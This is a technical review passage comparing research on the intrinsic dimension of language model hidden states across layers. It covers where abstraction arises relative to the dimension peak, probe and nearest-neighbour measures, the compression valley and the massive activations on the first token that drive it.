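*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* also measures Pythia during training, using ten checkpoints for each model size from step 0 onwards. The prompts were short arithmetic questions, such as adding two numbers. A hump again emerged during training, with the estimate rising in the early layers, peaking in the middle and falling towards the output. The larger models also developed a pronounced low point, which is less visible in Cheng and colleagues' curves for ordinary text.

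### Later measurements

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) repeats the measurement on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the estimated dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six. Three of the models, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a newer, larger OLMo, were not in the original study. The replication isn't fully independent, because it shares two authors with the original and adapts its code, but it uses TwoNN instead of GRIDE and sequences of 100 words instead of 20.

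The second peak was less stable, appearing in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen but not in Llama or Mistral, where Cheng and colleagues had seen one. Both studies used the same versions of Llama and Mistral, so the difference must come from the text or the method, and the second peak may be a sampling effect. The first peak also depends somewhat on the input. On constructed sentences with ambiguous and unambiguous relative clauses, the estimate tended to fall across the layers instead of rising and then falling.

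*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) covers many more models, 28 in all, including the GPT-2, Phi, Gemma and Llama families. It estimates the dimension of the last-token vectors of multiple-choice questions, using datasets of 872 to 7,600 questions each. The estimates from maximum likelihood, TwoNN and GRIDE were mostly between 5 and 37, though the vectors typically had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. When the researchers aligned the models by relative depth, the models' dimension profiles correlated strongly. Larger models tended to peak earlier and end at a lower value.

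However, the clearest hump in this study is in the output that each feed-forward network adds to the residual stream. The estimates for the stream itself, where Cheng and colleagues found their peak, changed more smoothly and more often in a single direction. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since one caption also mentions a sharp peak in the residual stream.

The text may account for part of the difference, since all the questions in a dataset follow one template, whereas the sequences in the earlier study stop at arbitrary words. Among the multiple-choice datasets, the peak also varied with the task. It was sharp for questions about cause and effect and flatter for questions about science and engineering. In Image GPT, Valeriani and colleagues obtained nearly the same profile whether they took the vectors after a layer's first normalisation step (which rescales each vector)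 or after its attention step.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) provides a third recent set of measurements. The paper is mainly a mathematical theory of how continuous hidden states relate to a finite vocabulary, which Mabrok tests on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The estimated ID is 1 to 3 per cent of the number of coordinates, or about 8 to 23 for a model with 768 coordinates. The same percentages would give 41 to 123 for a model with 4,096 coordinates, well above the order of ten that Cheng and colleagues found, so a fixed percentage is unlikely to hold for larger models.

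Mabrok describes the profile as a universal hourglass. A literal hourglass is wide at both ends and narrow in the middle, which resembles the curves of the protein models more than a single hump. Mabrok's theory also concerns a different set of points, every hidden state that any text can produce at a given layer, so it combines variation between texts with variation between the tokens of one text.

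The first point of any profile needs particular caution. Mabrok cites a statistical test by Robinson and colleagues, who found that the vectors in the embedding table do not form a manifold, and therefore applies the theory only from the first layer onwards. Last-token clouds have a further problem. Before the first layer, a token's vector contains no information about its context, so in a model that doesn't add position information to the embeddings, all texts that end in the same token share the same point. An estimator based on ratios of distances can't use the resulting distances of zero. A rise from the embedding table to the first few layers may therefore mostly reflect context separating points that were initially identical.

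### Which models researchers have measured

The table gives the main features of the published curves. Heights are not directly comparable between rows, because averaging over tokens lowers the estimate and the estimators use neighbourhoods of different sizes. Every point cloud is across-prompt, with one point per protein, image or text.

| Study | Model | Cloud | Estimator | Peak | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
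| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 (35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters) | Proteins, averaged over tokens | TwoNN | About 20, 25 and 32, in the first third | Plateau at 5 to 7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Image GPT (76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion) | Images, averaged over tokens | TwoNN | About 25, 28 and 32 | About 22, near 0.4 of the depth |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Sentences from film reviews | TwoNN | Three peaks | Two, the first at 0.3 of the depth |
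| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B | 20-word sequences, last token | GRIDE | Order of ten, from layer 6 or 7 to about 20 of 32 | Between the first and second peaks |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT 6.7B | 20-word sequences, last token | GRIDE | Order of ten, from layer 17 to 23 of 32 | Between the first and second peaks |
| *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* | Six models (7 to 14 billion) | 100-word sequences, last token | TwoNN | Middle layers | Before a late second peak in three models |
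| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 models (14 million to 13 billion) | Multiple-choice questions, last token | Maximum likelihood, TwoNN, GRIDE | Middle layers, clearest in feed-forward outputs; estimates mostly between 5 and 37 | Decline towards the last layers |

For text, the measured models range from 14 million to 70 billion parameters, but most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion. The only larger model in the table is Llama 2 70B, which was measured on a single dataset. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and nearly all are base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. The exceptions are the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*.

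Limited computing power is one reason for the lack of measurements on the largest models, and the 2026 replication cites it as the reason for stopping at 14 billion parameters. Estimating the dimension is the quicker step. On the cluster that Cheng and colleagues used, it took about half an hour for each model and corpus, while collecting the hidden states took a few hours.

Access is a harder limit to overcome, because measuring an ID profile requires the hidden states at every layer, and companies that offer a model only as an online service do not provide them. Researchers can download the weights of every model in the table, but outsiders cannot measure closed commercial models, so there is no independent evidence on whether the largest of these have a similar profile. Tracking the profile during training also requires checkpoints, which few developers publish. Pythia's developers released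 154 for each model, but Valeriani and colleagues had to get the ESM-2 checkpoints privately from Roshan Rao, who worked on the ESM models.

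## Is abstraction found at the peak or in the low-dimensional layers after it?

Valeriani and colleagues found the most abstract representations in layers where the estimated ID had fallen to a minimum. Cheng and colleagues found that abstract processing starts earlier, at the peak. Diego Doimo and Alessandro Laio co-wrote both papers. Both papers count a representation as abstract if it captures something that isn't visible on the surface of the input, such as the common ancestry of two proteins with very different sequences, or that a word makes no sense in its sentence. However, they use different tests, different data and mostly different kinds of model.

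### Neighbours that share a label

The nearest-neighbour test that Valeriani and colleagues used is called neighbourhood overlap. It is the share of neighbours with the same label, averaged over all N points:

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if point j is among the k nearest neighbours of point i, and Gᵢⱼ is 1 if the two points have the same label. Each is 0 otherwise. If eight in ten of a point's neighbours share its label on average, the overlap is 0.8.

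For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor and similar structures but often very dissimilar amino acid sequences. The test set had 10,256 proteins in 288 superfamilies, and k was 10. Valeriani and colleagues left out neighbours from the same family, a narrower group of closer relatives, so the overlap reflects only distant relationships. The vectors that enter the first layer held no information about these relationships. The overlap then grew smoothly through the ID peak, reached about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau, and fell to 0.4 in the last layer. Biologists search for a protein's distant relatives by looking for its nearest neighbours, and in a separate test with another protein model, searching in a plateau layer instead of the last layer improved accuracy by about 6 per cent.

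For images, the labels were 300 object classes with 300 photographs each, and the number of nearest neighbours, k, was 30. Random neighbours would share an image's class about 0.3 per cent of the time. The overlap peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three sizes of Image GPT, at 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 from the smallest model to the largest. These peaks are far above chance, but even in the largest model only about ten of an image's 30 nearest neighbours share its class.

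There is much less evidence from text. In Llama 2 70B, the overlap with the sentiment of film-review sentences was highest at the first ID minimum, 30% of the way through the layers. Valeriani and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

They recommend using the ID profile to choose a layer. The profile requires no labels, so someone with unlabelled data could find the relative minimum after the first peak and use that layer's representations for other tasks. The rule takes some care to apply. The lowest point of the whole profile may be the wrong choice, because the estimate can be lower still near the input or output, where the representations are less abstract. The smallest Image GPT has a single hump with no second peak, yet its overlap peaks at the same depth as in the larger models. Llama 2 70B has two minima, and only the first coincided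 with the highest overlap.

### What probes and classifiers can extract

Cheng and colleagues trained probes on a standard collection of test sentences by Conneau and colleagues (2018). Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance in every layer, so the main probes were not just memorising examples.

Surface information declined through the peak. Accuracy at predicting a sentence's length began to fall steeply when the ID peak began, or shortly before. In OPT, whose peak comes late, this accuracy was fairly stable in the early layers and fell substantially only once the peak began. Accuracy at recognising which words occur in a sentence also dropped after the first few layers, but tended to recover after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model encodes concrete words again as it prepares its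 output.

The syntactic and semantic tasks were to detect swapped neighbouring words, swapped clauses, and a noun or verb replaced at random, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility". Accuracy generally reached its ceiling within the ID peak, which comes later in OPT than in the other models. It then stayed roughly constant, although in OLMo it sometimes rose again at the second ID peak. The smaller and larger Pythia models had the same pattern.

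The transfer tasks gave a similar result. Linear classifiers trained on 25,000 film reviews, and others trained on about 30,600 online comments, nearly reached their best accuracy in the peak layers and stayed at about that level in later layers.

The layers before the peak are therefore worse for these tasks than the peak layers, but the layers after it are about as good. "Within the peak" is also an imprecise location, because the peak covers about 14 of the 32 layers in four of the five models. Cheng and colleagues define the peak to include part of the descent, so a probe can reach its performance ceiling "within the peak" at a layer where the estimated ID is already falling.

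The ID profile and the probe results also come from different texts. Cheng and colleagues estimated the ID on their general corpora, and the probe sentences could have a different profile. They also left out five other tasks. On three of these, the probes performed near the ceiling in every layer, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to accidental cues in the data. The results on the other two were hard to interpret. The claim of a transition at the peak therefore rests on three syntactic and semantic tasks and two transfer tasks.

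### Information imbalance

Probes can only test for properties that a researcher thinks of. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared layers directly, using a measure called information imbalance. It asks whether points that are neighbours in one space are also close together in another:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᴮ(i, j(i)).

For each of the N points i, j(i) is the nearest neighbour of i in space A, and rᴮ(i, j(i)) is the rank of that neighbour in space B, where the closest point to i has rank 1. The sum divided by N is the average rank, so Δ is the average rank times 2/N. With 10,000 points, an average rank of 500 gives a Δ of 0.1. If space A carried no information about space B, the average rank would be about 5,000 and Δ would be about 1.

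The measure is asymmetric, unlike neighbourhood overlap between two layers. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, illustrate this with the parabola y = x². x determines y, but a positive y leaves two possible values of x, so x carries more information about y than y does about x.

In most of the models, the imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaked at around the same depth as the ID, though the pattern was less clear in OLMo. This means that texts that are neighbours at the ID peak are usually far apart in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the peak layers have replaced the initial information with higher-level information. The evidence for that is limited, because the last token's initial vector mostly reflects which word it is. The result shows that neighbours at the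 peak tend not to end in the same word, but it doesn't show what they have in common instead.

Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This number dipped at the peak in Llama, OPT and Pythia. The peak layers thus contain information that differs from that in both earlier and later layers. This doesn't fit well with the idea that later layers simply preserve the result of the peak, even though probe accuracy hardly changes.

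In the third comparison, the imbalance was low between the peak layers of different models, which suggests that separately trained models arrange the same texts in similar ways in these layers. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which had the highest estimated IDs, predicted the other models' peak layers better than those layers predicted them. But some pairs of layers outside the peaks also had low imbalance, so two models can arrange texts similarly without a high ID.

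### Averaged vectors and last tokens

Cheng and colleagues name both averaging over tokens and the nearest-neighbour test as possible reasons for the conflict. The estimator is a less likely cause, because *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* found the middle-layer peak with TwoNN, which Valeriani and colleagues also used.

Acevedo and colleagues, including Laio and another of Cheng's co-authors, tested how averaging token vectors affects abstraction. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, pairs of sentences from novels and their translations. If a layer represents meaning rather than wording, the neighbours of an English sentence should be translations of its Italian counterpart's neighbours, and the information imbalance between the two languages should be low. They represented each sentence by the vector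 of its last token, the average of its final tokens' vectors, or those same vectors joined into one long vector.

All three methods gave the lowest imbalance in the central layers. Using many tokens gave clearly better results than using one, and averaging gave the best. Averaging therefore seems to strengthen the semantic signal without moving it to different layers, which is evidence against averaging as the main explanation for the disagreement about where abstraction occurs. Averaging could still change the ID in those layers, which Acevedo and colleagues did not measure on these sentences.

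They also studied the largest Image GPT, using 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same kind of object. The imbalance was lowest at a relative depth of 0.42, close to the ID minimum that Valeriani and colleagues found in the same model. DINOv2, an image model that does not predict pixels, had its lowest imbalance in the last layer. The layer where abstract information is most concentrated therefore depends partly on the training task, and a rule based on proteins or images may not apply to text.

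### Nearest neighbours and trained probes

The choice between nearest neighbours and a trained probe matters because a probe can learn to ignore irrelevant directions. Suppose two classes differ along only one direction, in which their centres are four standard deviations apart, and the points vary just as much in D other directions unrelated to the class. With enough training examples, a linear classifier is right about 98 per cent of the time, whatever D is.

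Nearest neighbours depend on all the directions equally. If the variance in each direction is 1, the squared distance between two points is 16 larger on average when they belong to different classes. But the D irrelevant directions also make squared distances vary, with a standard deviation of √(8D). The difference of 16 is 2.5 times that standard deviation when D is 5, 0.8 times when D is 50, and only 0.25 times when D is 500. Neighbourhood overlap can therefore rise when a layer drops irrelevant directions, even if the layer has gained no information about the labels. Some of the match between high overlap and low ID may come from the way overlap is measured.

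This can't be the whole explanation, because two studies found a link between low dimension and abstraction using trained classifiers, or probes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tested whether models represent patterns such as ABBA separately from the words that fill them. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA but share no words. The researchers trained probes to recognise patterns in one vocabulary and tested them on another. These probes became more accurate in the middle layers, while probes for the identity of a visible word became less accurate. The estimated ID fell at a similar depth.

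The vectors came from the last position, as in Cheng and colleagues' study, so this result weakens both explanations based on method. But the comparison is imperfect because the ID estimates came from solutions to school mathematics problems, while the probes used four-word patterns. The probes were also trained on the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream, not on the hidden state, so they show what a layer contributes but not all the information available at that layer.

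In the second study, *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) used 928 abstracts of medical papers and two encoder models, which read the context on both sides of each word. For each part of speech, they averaged the vectors of those words in each abstract and trained a linear classifier to predict the medical specialty. Classification was more accurate in layers with a lower estimated ID, especially when the vectors came from determiners, pronouns and prepositions. These words carry almost no medical information by themselves, so the information must have come from the words around them.

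Vallisa and colleagues used within-prompt IDs and tested only encoders, so their result doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues. The result is also a correlation across the layers of a network, which would appear even if ID tended to fall and accuracy tended to rise with depth for separate reasons.

For linear dimension, the pattern across layers is less consistent between model families. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* measured it on texts about different scientific topics. The representations were most compressed in the middle layers of the Llama models, but in the early and final layers of the GPT and Gemma models.

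### Topics before the peak and answers after it

Cheng and colleagues estimated the ID on one set of texts and abstraction on another. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) measured both on the same last-token vectors, using 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It compared few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights, with fine-tuning on similar questions.

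In Llama 3 8B, the estimated ID rose from 2.5 after the first attention step to a peak around layer 16 of 32, and then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was about 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples, and 21 after fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues then looked for clusters, meaning dense regions of points separated by sparser ones, and compared them with the subjects of the questions. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the subjects and 1 if they match perfectly.

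With five examples in the prompt, the index reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral. The clusters matched the subjects best in the first few layers, well before the ID peak. At layer 4 of Llama 3 8B, more than 80 per cent of the points in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject, and clusters for related subjects, such as mathematics and physics, were close together. With no examples, the index stayed below 0.27.

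Clusters for the answers formed after the peak. In the second half of the network, the fine-tuned models had four or five large clusters, each consisting mostly of questions with the same answer letter. With fine-tuning, the index for the answers rose to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, 0.45 in Llama 3 70B and 0.2 in Mistral. With few-shot prompting, it stayed below 0.05 in the two smaller models but reached 0.35 to 0.40 in Llama 3 70B. Prompted and fine-tuned models can thus get similar test scores with quite different internal arrangements.

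Doimo and colleagues found that representations group most clearly by subject before the peak and by answer after it. They regard the peak as a boundary between layers with different functions, not as the place where abstraction is found. Their result also shows that the location depends on the property. In Cheng and colleagues' study, performance on the word-order and plausibility tasks reaches its ceiling within the peak.

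But a grouping by subject may not be very abstract. Technical vocabulary often reveals the topic, and Vallisa and colleagues found that nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs could already identify the medical specialty in the earliest layers. The five-example prompts make the task even easier. MMLU provides only five such examples per subject, so prompts on the same subject presumably contain the same examples and share most of their text. The early clusters may reflect those shared words. An answer letter is not an abstract property of the question either, since the order of the options is arbitrary.

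Doimo and colleagues also found that the ID peak was weaker in the Llama 2 family and missing in Llama 2 7B. The number of clusters still fell in the middle of that network, and the change from subjects to answers still occurred, so the transition doesn't require an ID peak, at least in this model.

### Similar depths, different dimensions

This matters for the dispute because the only large text model that Valeriani and colleagues measured was Llama 2 70B, which belongs to the family with the weaker peak. The sentiment overlap was highest at a depth within the ID peak of most models that Cheng and colleagues studied, and Cheng and colleagues' sentiment classifiers approached their best accuracy within that peak. The two papers' results therefore agree fairly well on the depth at which sentiment becomes clear, but differ on whether the estimated ID there is high or low. Differences between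 the models or the texts could explain this.

The translation results suggest that abstraction is found near the end of the peak. Acevedo and colleagues found that the best layers of DeepSeek-V3 included those at a relative depth of about 0.6, and that the best layer of Llama 3 8B was slightly deeper than DeepSeek-V3's. In Llama 3 8B, the ID peak is mostly over by 0.6. This comparison is rough because the ID estimates and the translation results come from different texts, but it fits the finding in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* that two text models predicted brain activity best just after a phase of high ID.

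Most plausibly, abstract information first becomes available while the ID is high and is more cleanly organised once the ID has fallen. A trained probe can extract the information as soon as it is present, so its accuracy levels off early. Neighbourhood overlap keeps rising until the irrelevant variation has gone. If so, both papers' measurements are correct, and their results differ because a probe and a nearest-neighbour test measure different properties.

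In language models, there are two difficulties with locating abstraction in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Information about individual words partly returns after the peak, so the later layers don't only remove surface detail. The fall in ID may also reflect preparation for the next word, which would group texts with the same likely continuation even if their meanings differ. Separating these possibilities would require measuring the ID profile, neighbourhood overlap and probe accuracy on the same texts, with both averaged and last-token vectors.

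### The theoretical cases for high and low dimension

Cheng and colleagues cite theoretical work on both sides of this question. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) linked high dimension to learning new concepts from a few examples, and Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) linked it to representations that generalise well. Cohen and colleagues (2020) and others, mainly in artificial and biological vision, linked low dimension to robustness against noise and to classes that are easier to separate with a flat boundary.

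Extra dimensions can make labels easier to separate. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin, with sides parallel to the axes, and each diagonal pair has its own label. No straight line separates the two labels, but a flat plane does if we add a third coordinate equal to the product of the first two, because that product is positive for one label and negative for the other. Valeriani and colleagues compare the expansion in the early layers to kernel methods, an older family of machine learning techniques that use the same idea.

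But this argument is about linear dimension. If points fill the whole square, adding the third coordinate bends it into a saddle, which is still a two-dimensional surface. The linear dimension rises from 2 to 3, but the ID stays at 2. The benefit of a kernel-like expansion therefore doesn't explain why the estimated ID peaks.

A simple learner with only a few examples of each new concept can average each concept's examples and assign a new item to the nearest average. Irrelevant features of the examples cause errors if they happen to resemble those of the new item. These chance resemblances are weaker when the irrelevant variation is spread over more dimensions, because the typical cosine between two random directions in D dimensions is about 1/√D, or 0.32 for ten dimensions and 0.1 for a hundred.

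The clearest argument for low dimension is that it allows more noise to be removed. If equal random noise affects all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state, but the useful variation lies in a flat ten-dimensional subspace, projecting the state onto that subspace removes all but 0.24 per cent of the noise variance. Projecting onto a curved surface is harder, but the principle is the same.

The two cases are compatible if they apply to different parts of the same cloud. A flat boundary can separate many classes in more ways when their centres spread out in many directions. Separation is also easier when the points around each centre vary in few directions that matter for the boundary. An estimator such as TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, can't measure both. Where most neighbours share a label, as on the protein plateau, it mainly measures variation within a class. We can infer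 little from a low estimate there about how many dimensions separate the classes, which could still be spread across many.

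## Why do other measures show compression in the same middle layers?

The studies compared so far mostly find a high estimated ID somewhere in the middle layers, but matrix-based entropy gives nearly the opposite result. This measure is computed from the hidden states of all the tokens in one text, and it is low when a few directions hold most of the variance. In many language models it drops almost to zero in the middle of the network and recovers near the output, a pattern known as the compression valley. In Llama 3 8B, the across-prompt ID peaks between about layers 7 and 20, yet the within-prompt entropy falls to about 0.02 bits, which is equivalent to barely more than one direction.

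Both results can be correct because the two clouds contain different points. The first token of a text dominates the within-prompt entropy but is not in the across-prompt cloud, which contains only the last token of each text.

### The compression valley

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the causal model Pythia with BERT, which reads context on both sides, and Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. It measured prompt entropy, the entropy of the token representations within a passage, on many Wikipedia passages. In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was deeper in larger models. It also grew during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing. BERT's entropy stayed high in all layers, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

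They also tested every layer's vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which measures how useful vectors are for classifying, clustering, ranking and comparing texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The improvement averaged 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues connect the two findings through the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation discards as much of the input as possible while keeping what is needed for prediction. In this interpretation, the middle layers filter out redundant detail, which lowers the entropy. The researchers attribute the entropy valley to autoregressive training rather than to language, because AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture, also has a valley and reaches its best accuracy in the middle layers.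 Four image models trained with other methods improved steadily towards the last layer.

Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also outperformed the last layer in BERT and Mamba, which lack a deep entropy valley, so a deep valley isn't necessary for useful middle layers. Their interpretation of entropy also changes between experiments. They interpret low entropy as useful filtering in one experiment, but when a version of Qwen 2.5 with further training on mathematics and worked reasoning had higher prompt entropy than the original, they interpreted this as keeping more context for reasoning.

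### How one token can flatten the whole matrix

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the compression to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of one token's hidden state, usually the first token's. These values can make that token's vector a thousand or more times as long as the other tokens' vectors.

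To see the effect, place the hidden states of a text in a matrix X, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction, so that α is 0 if the other tokens are all perpendicular to it and 1 if they are all parallel to it. The squared largest singular value of X, written σ₁², is the most squared length that any single direction can hold. It satisfies

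σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof takes one step. The direction of the first token already holds M from that token and αR from the rest, and the best direction cannot hold less than this one. Since the whole matrix has a squared length of M + R, the leading direction's share is at least

p = (M + αR)/(M + R).

The entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread equally over the other directions. If the matrix has r directions in total, this gives the bound

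H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1).

Suppose the first token has a squared length of 1,000,000 and 99 other tokens each have a squared length of 1. Even if none of the others point in the first token's direction, the leading direction accounts for just over 99.99 per cent of the total squared length. Since there are at most 100 directions, the entropy is at most about 0.0021 bits. If all 100 tokens had a squared length of 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the entropy would be 6.64 bits.

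The other 99 tokens hardly affect the entropy. It is 0.0015 bits if they are perpendicular to the first token and identical to each other, and 0.0021 bits if they are also perpendicular to each other. A text whose tokens all have different representations would therefore look almost as compressed as one whose representations are all the same after the first token. Subtracting the mean first doesn't help, because the first token is still an outlier.

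The effect depends on a large difference in length. If the first token is only ten times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 100, while theirs add up to 99. The bound then allows an entropy equivalent to about 20 directions.

This also suggests a different explanation for one of Skean and colleagues' findings. They measured the entropy inside each layer and found that it dropped markedly only after the layer's output was added to the residual stream, which they interpreted as the residual connection filtering noise. The same drop would occur if an early layer had written a very large vector into the stream, because the stream carries that vector forward and the outputs of later layers do not contain it.

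### Tests of the mechanism

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues first checked whether the two events occur together. They ran about 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the length of the first token's vector and the entropy at each layer. The length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Results were similar on code, web pages and harder mathematics.

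The correlation is less informative than its size suggests, because both quantities change abruptly in a few layers and little elsewhere. A high value mainly means that the jumps occur in the same layers. The correlation is also a poor measure for Llama 3 8B, where the first token's vector is very long in almost every layer, so there is little change to correlate. The researchers also tested models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but used only one mathematics problem for these.

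Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on Llama 3 8B in which the researchers removed only what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The first token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up in stages across more than one layer. Removing one stage reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

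The paper doesn't make clear how much entropy the intervention restores, because it gives the values in bits but describes the plotted quantity as normalised entropy. A value of 0.5 bits would mean only 1.4 effective directions, so the tokens would still be highly compressed without the massive activation. If the values are normalised, 0.5 is half of the maximum entropy, which would mean about ten effective directions for a text of 100 tokens.

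The intervention also changes the model's computation, not just the measurement, because later tokens attend to the first one and their states may change when its state changes. A cleaner check would run the model normally, drop the first row of X, and recompute the entropy at every layer. Any remaining valley would reflect the other tokens. The check would also have to drop any other token with a massive activation, since the bound assumes only one such token and some models have several.

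The share held by the largest direction helps distinguish the two cases. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks both this share and the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy, for a covariance matrix over token positions. A single massive activation would produce a share close to 1, whereas a low effective rank with a smaller leading share would point to compression across several directions.

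### How massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token is so often the one affected. The researchers found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them forward until a few late blocks add matching values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. In Qwen3 8B, they last from the seventh of 36 layers to the final two.

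In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward network strongly amplifies. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

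This offers another reason why autoregressive models have the valley and BERT doesn't. When attention runs in both directions, the first token draws on the whole text, so its transformation can vary from one text to another. The contrast that Skean and colleagues found between training methods fits this explanation and an information bottleneck equally well.

The details of the amplification are still in dispute. Sun and colleagues assume that the activation function inside the feed-forward network leaves the first token's values almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this was approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the amplification to a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input, at a fixed position in each model. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, this coordinate was 8.8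 for the first token, while all the token's other coordinates were below 2 in absolute value.

To test this, they fed the network random vectors. It produced massive activations when they moved the largest value to that coordinate, but not when they moved it to either of two others. The texts in this part of their study were strings of five randomly chosen tokens, so a massive activation doesn't require a meaningful sentence.

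Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the origin to one layer, where normalisation and the feed-forward network together amplify the first token. They tested inputs from different tasks in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token, and found that after that layer the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction for every input and changed little until late in the network. The vector that dominates the entropy therefore contains almost no information about the text.

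### High dimension and low entropy in the same layer

Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's hidden state from each sequence, so the first token's massive activation cannot flatten their point cloud. The last token can attend to the first, but this doesn't put the first token's extreme values into the last token's hidden state.

The choice of measure matters even when the first token is included. Suppose a within-prompt cloud has 1,023 ordinary tokens and a TwoNN estimate of 10. Adding one token a thousand times as far away raises the estimate only to about 10.01, because the token's two nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance from it and the log of the ratio of those distances is close to zero. Entropy weights each point by its squared length, so the same token can determine almost the whole result. Viswanathan and colleagues could therefore estimate an ID of roughly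 10 within a prompt although the entropy is close to that of a single direction.

Averaging over tokens brings the first token back into the across-prompt cloud. With a norm of 1,000, the first token's vector adds a vector of norm 50 to the average of a 20-token text and one of norm 25 to that of a 40-token text. This would shift the cloud without changing its shape if all the texts were equally long, but if their lengths vary, distances between averaged vectors could mostly reflect differences in token count.

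Unequal lengths also limit a theorem that Skean and colleagues use to connect the two levels, because its proof assumes that all token vectors have the same length. A massive activation violates that assumption. If the assumption held, strong compression within prompts would restrict how widely the averaged vectors of different prompts can spread, which would be hard to reconcile with a high across-prompt ID in the same layers.

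The two phenomena can also occur separately. Shuffling the words nearly eliminated the across-prompt ID peak, but massive activations appear even on random tokens. Llama 2 7B has massive activations through most of its depth, yet Doimo and colleagues found no ID peak in it. The high ID is therefore not the same phenomenon as the entropy valley measured in a different way.

### Does the compression have a function?

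Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the valley reflects a real phase of computation rather than a flaw in the measurement. They propose three phases: mix, compress and refine. In the mix phase, roughly the first fifth of the network, attention spreads widely and each token's vector takes in information from its context. In the compress phase, massive activations appear and many attention heads (the parallel units that make up self-attention) direct most of their attention to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The first token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, so attending to it leaves the other tokens nearly unchanged. In the refine phase, from about 85 per cent of the depth, the token vectors become more equal in length and attention shifts to specific positions, which helps the model choose the next word.

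Task performance partly follows these phases. On the 32 MTEB tasks, layers between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth outperformed early and late layers by 10 to 20 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, read directly from each layer's predictions, stayed mostly flat until about halfway through the model and then rose. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that compressed layers suit tasks such as classification, and that generating text needs the later expansion.

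The overlap in layers is too imprecise to support that conclusion by itself. Massive activations can last from the second layer to the second-last, so entropy is low across most of the network and can't be used to identify the layers that classify best. A direct test would remove the massive activation and check whether the middle layers lose their advantage on MTEB.

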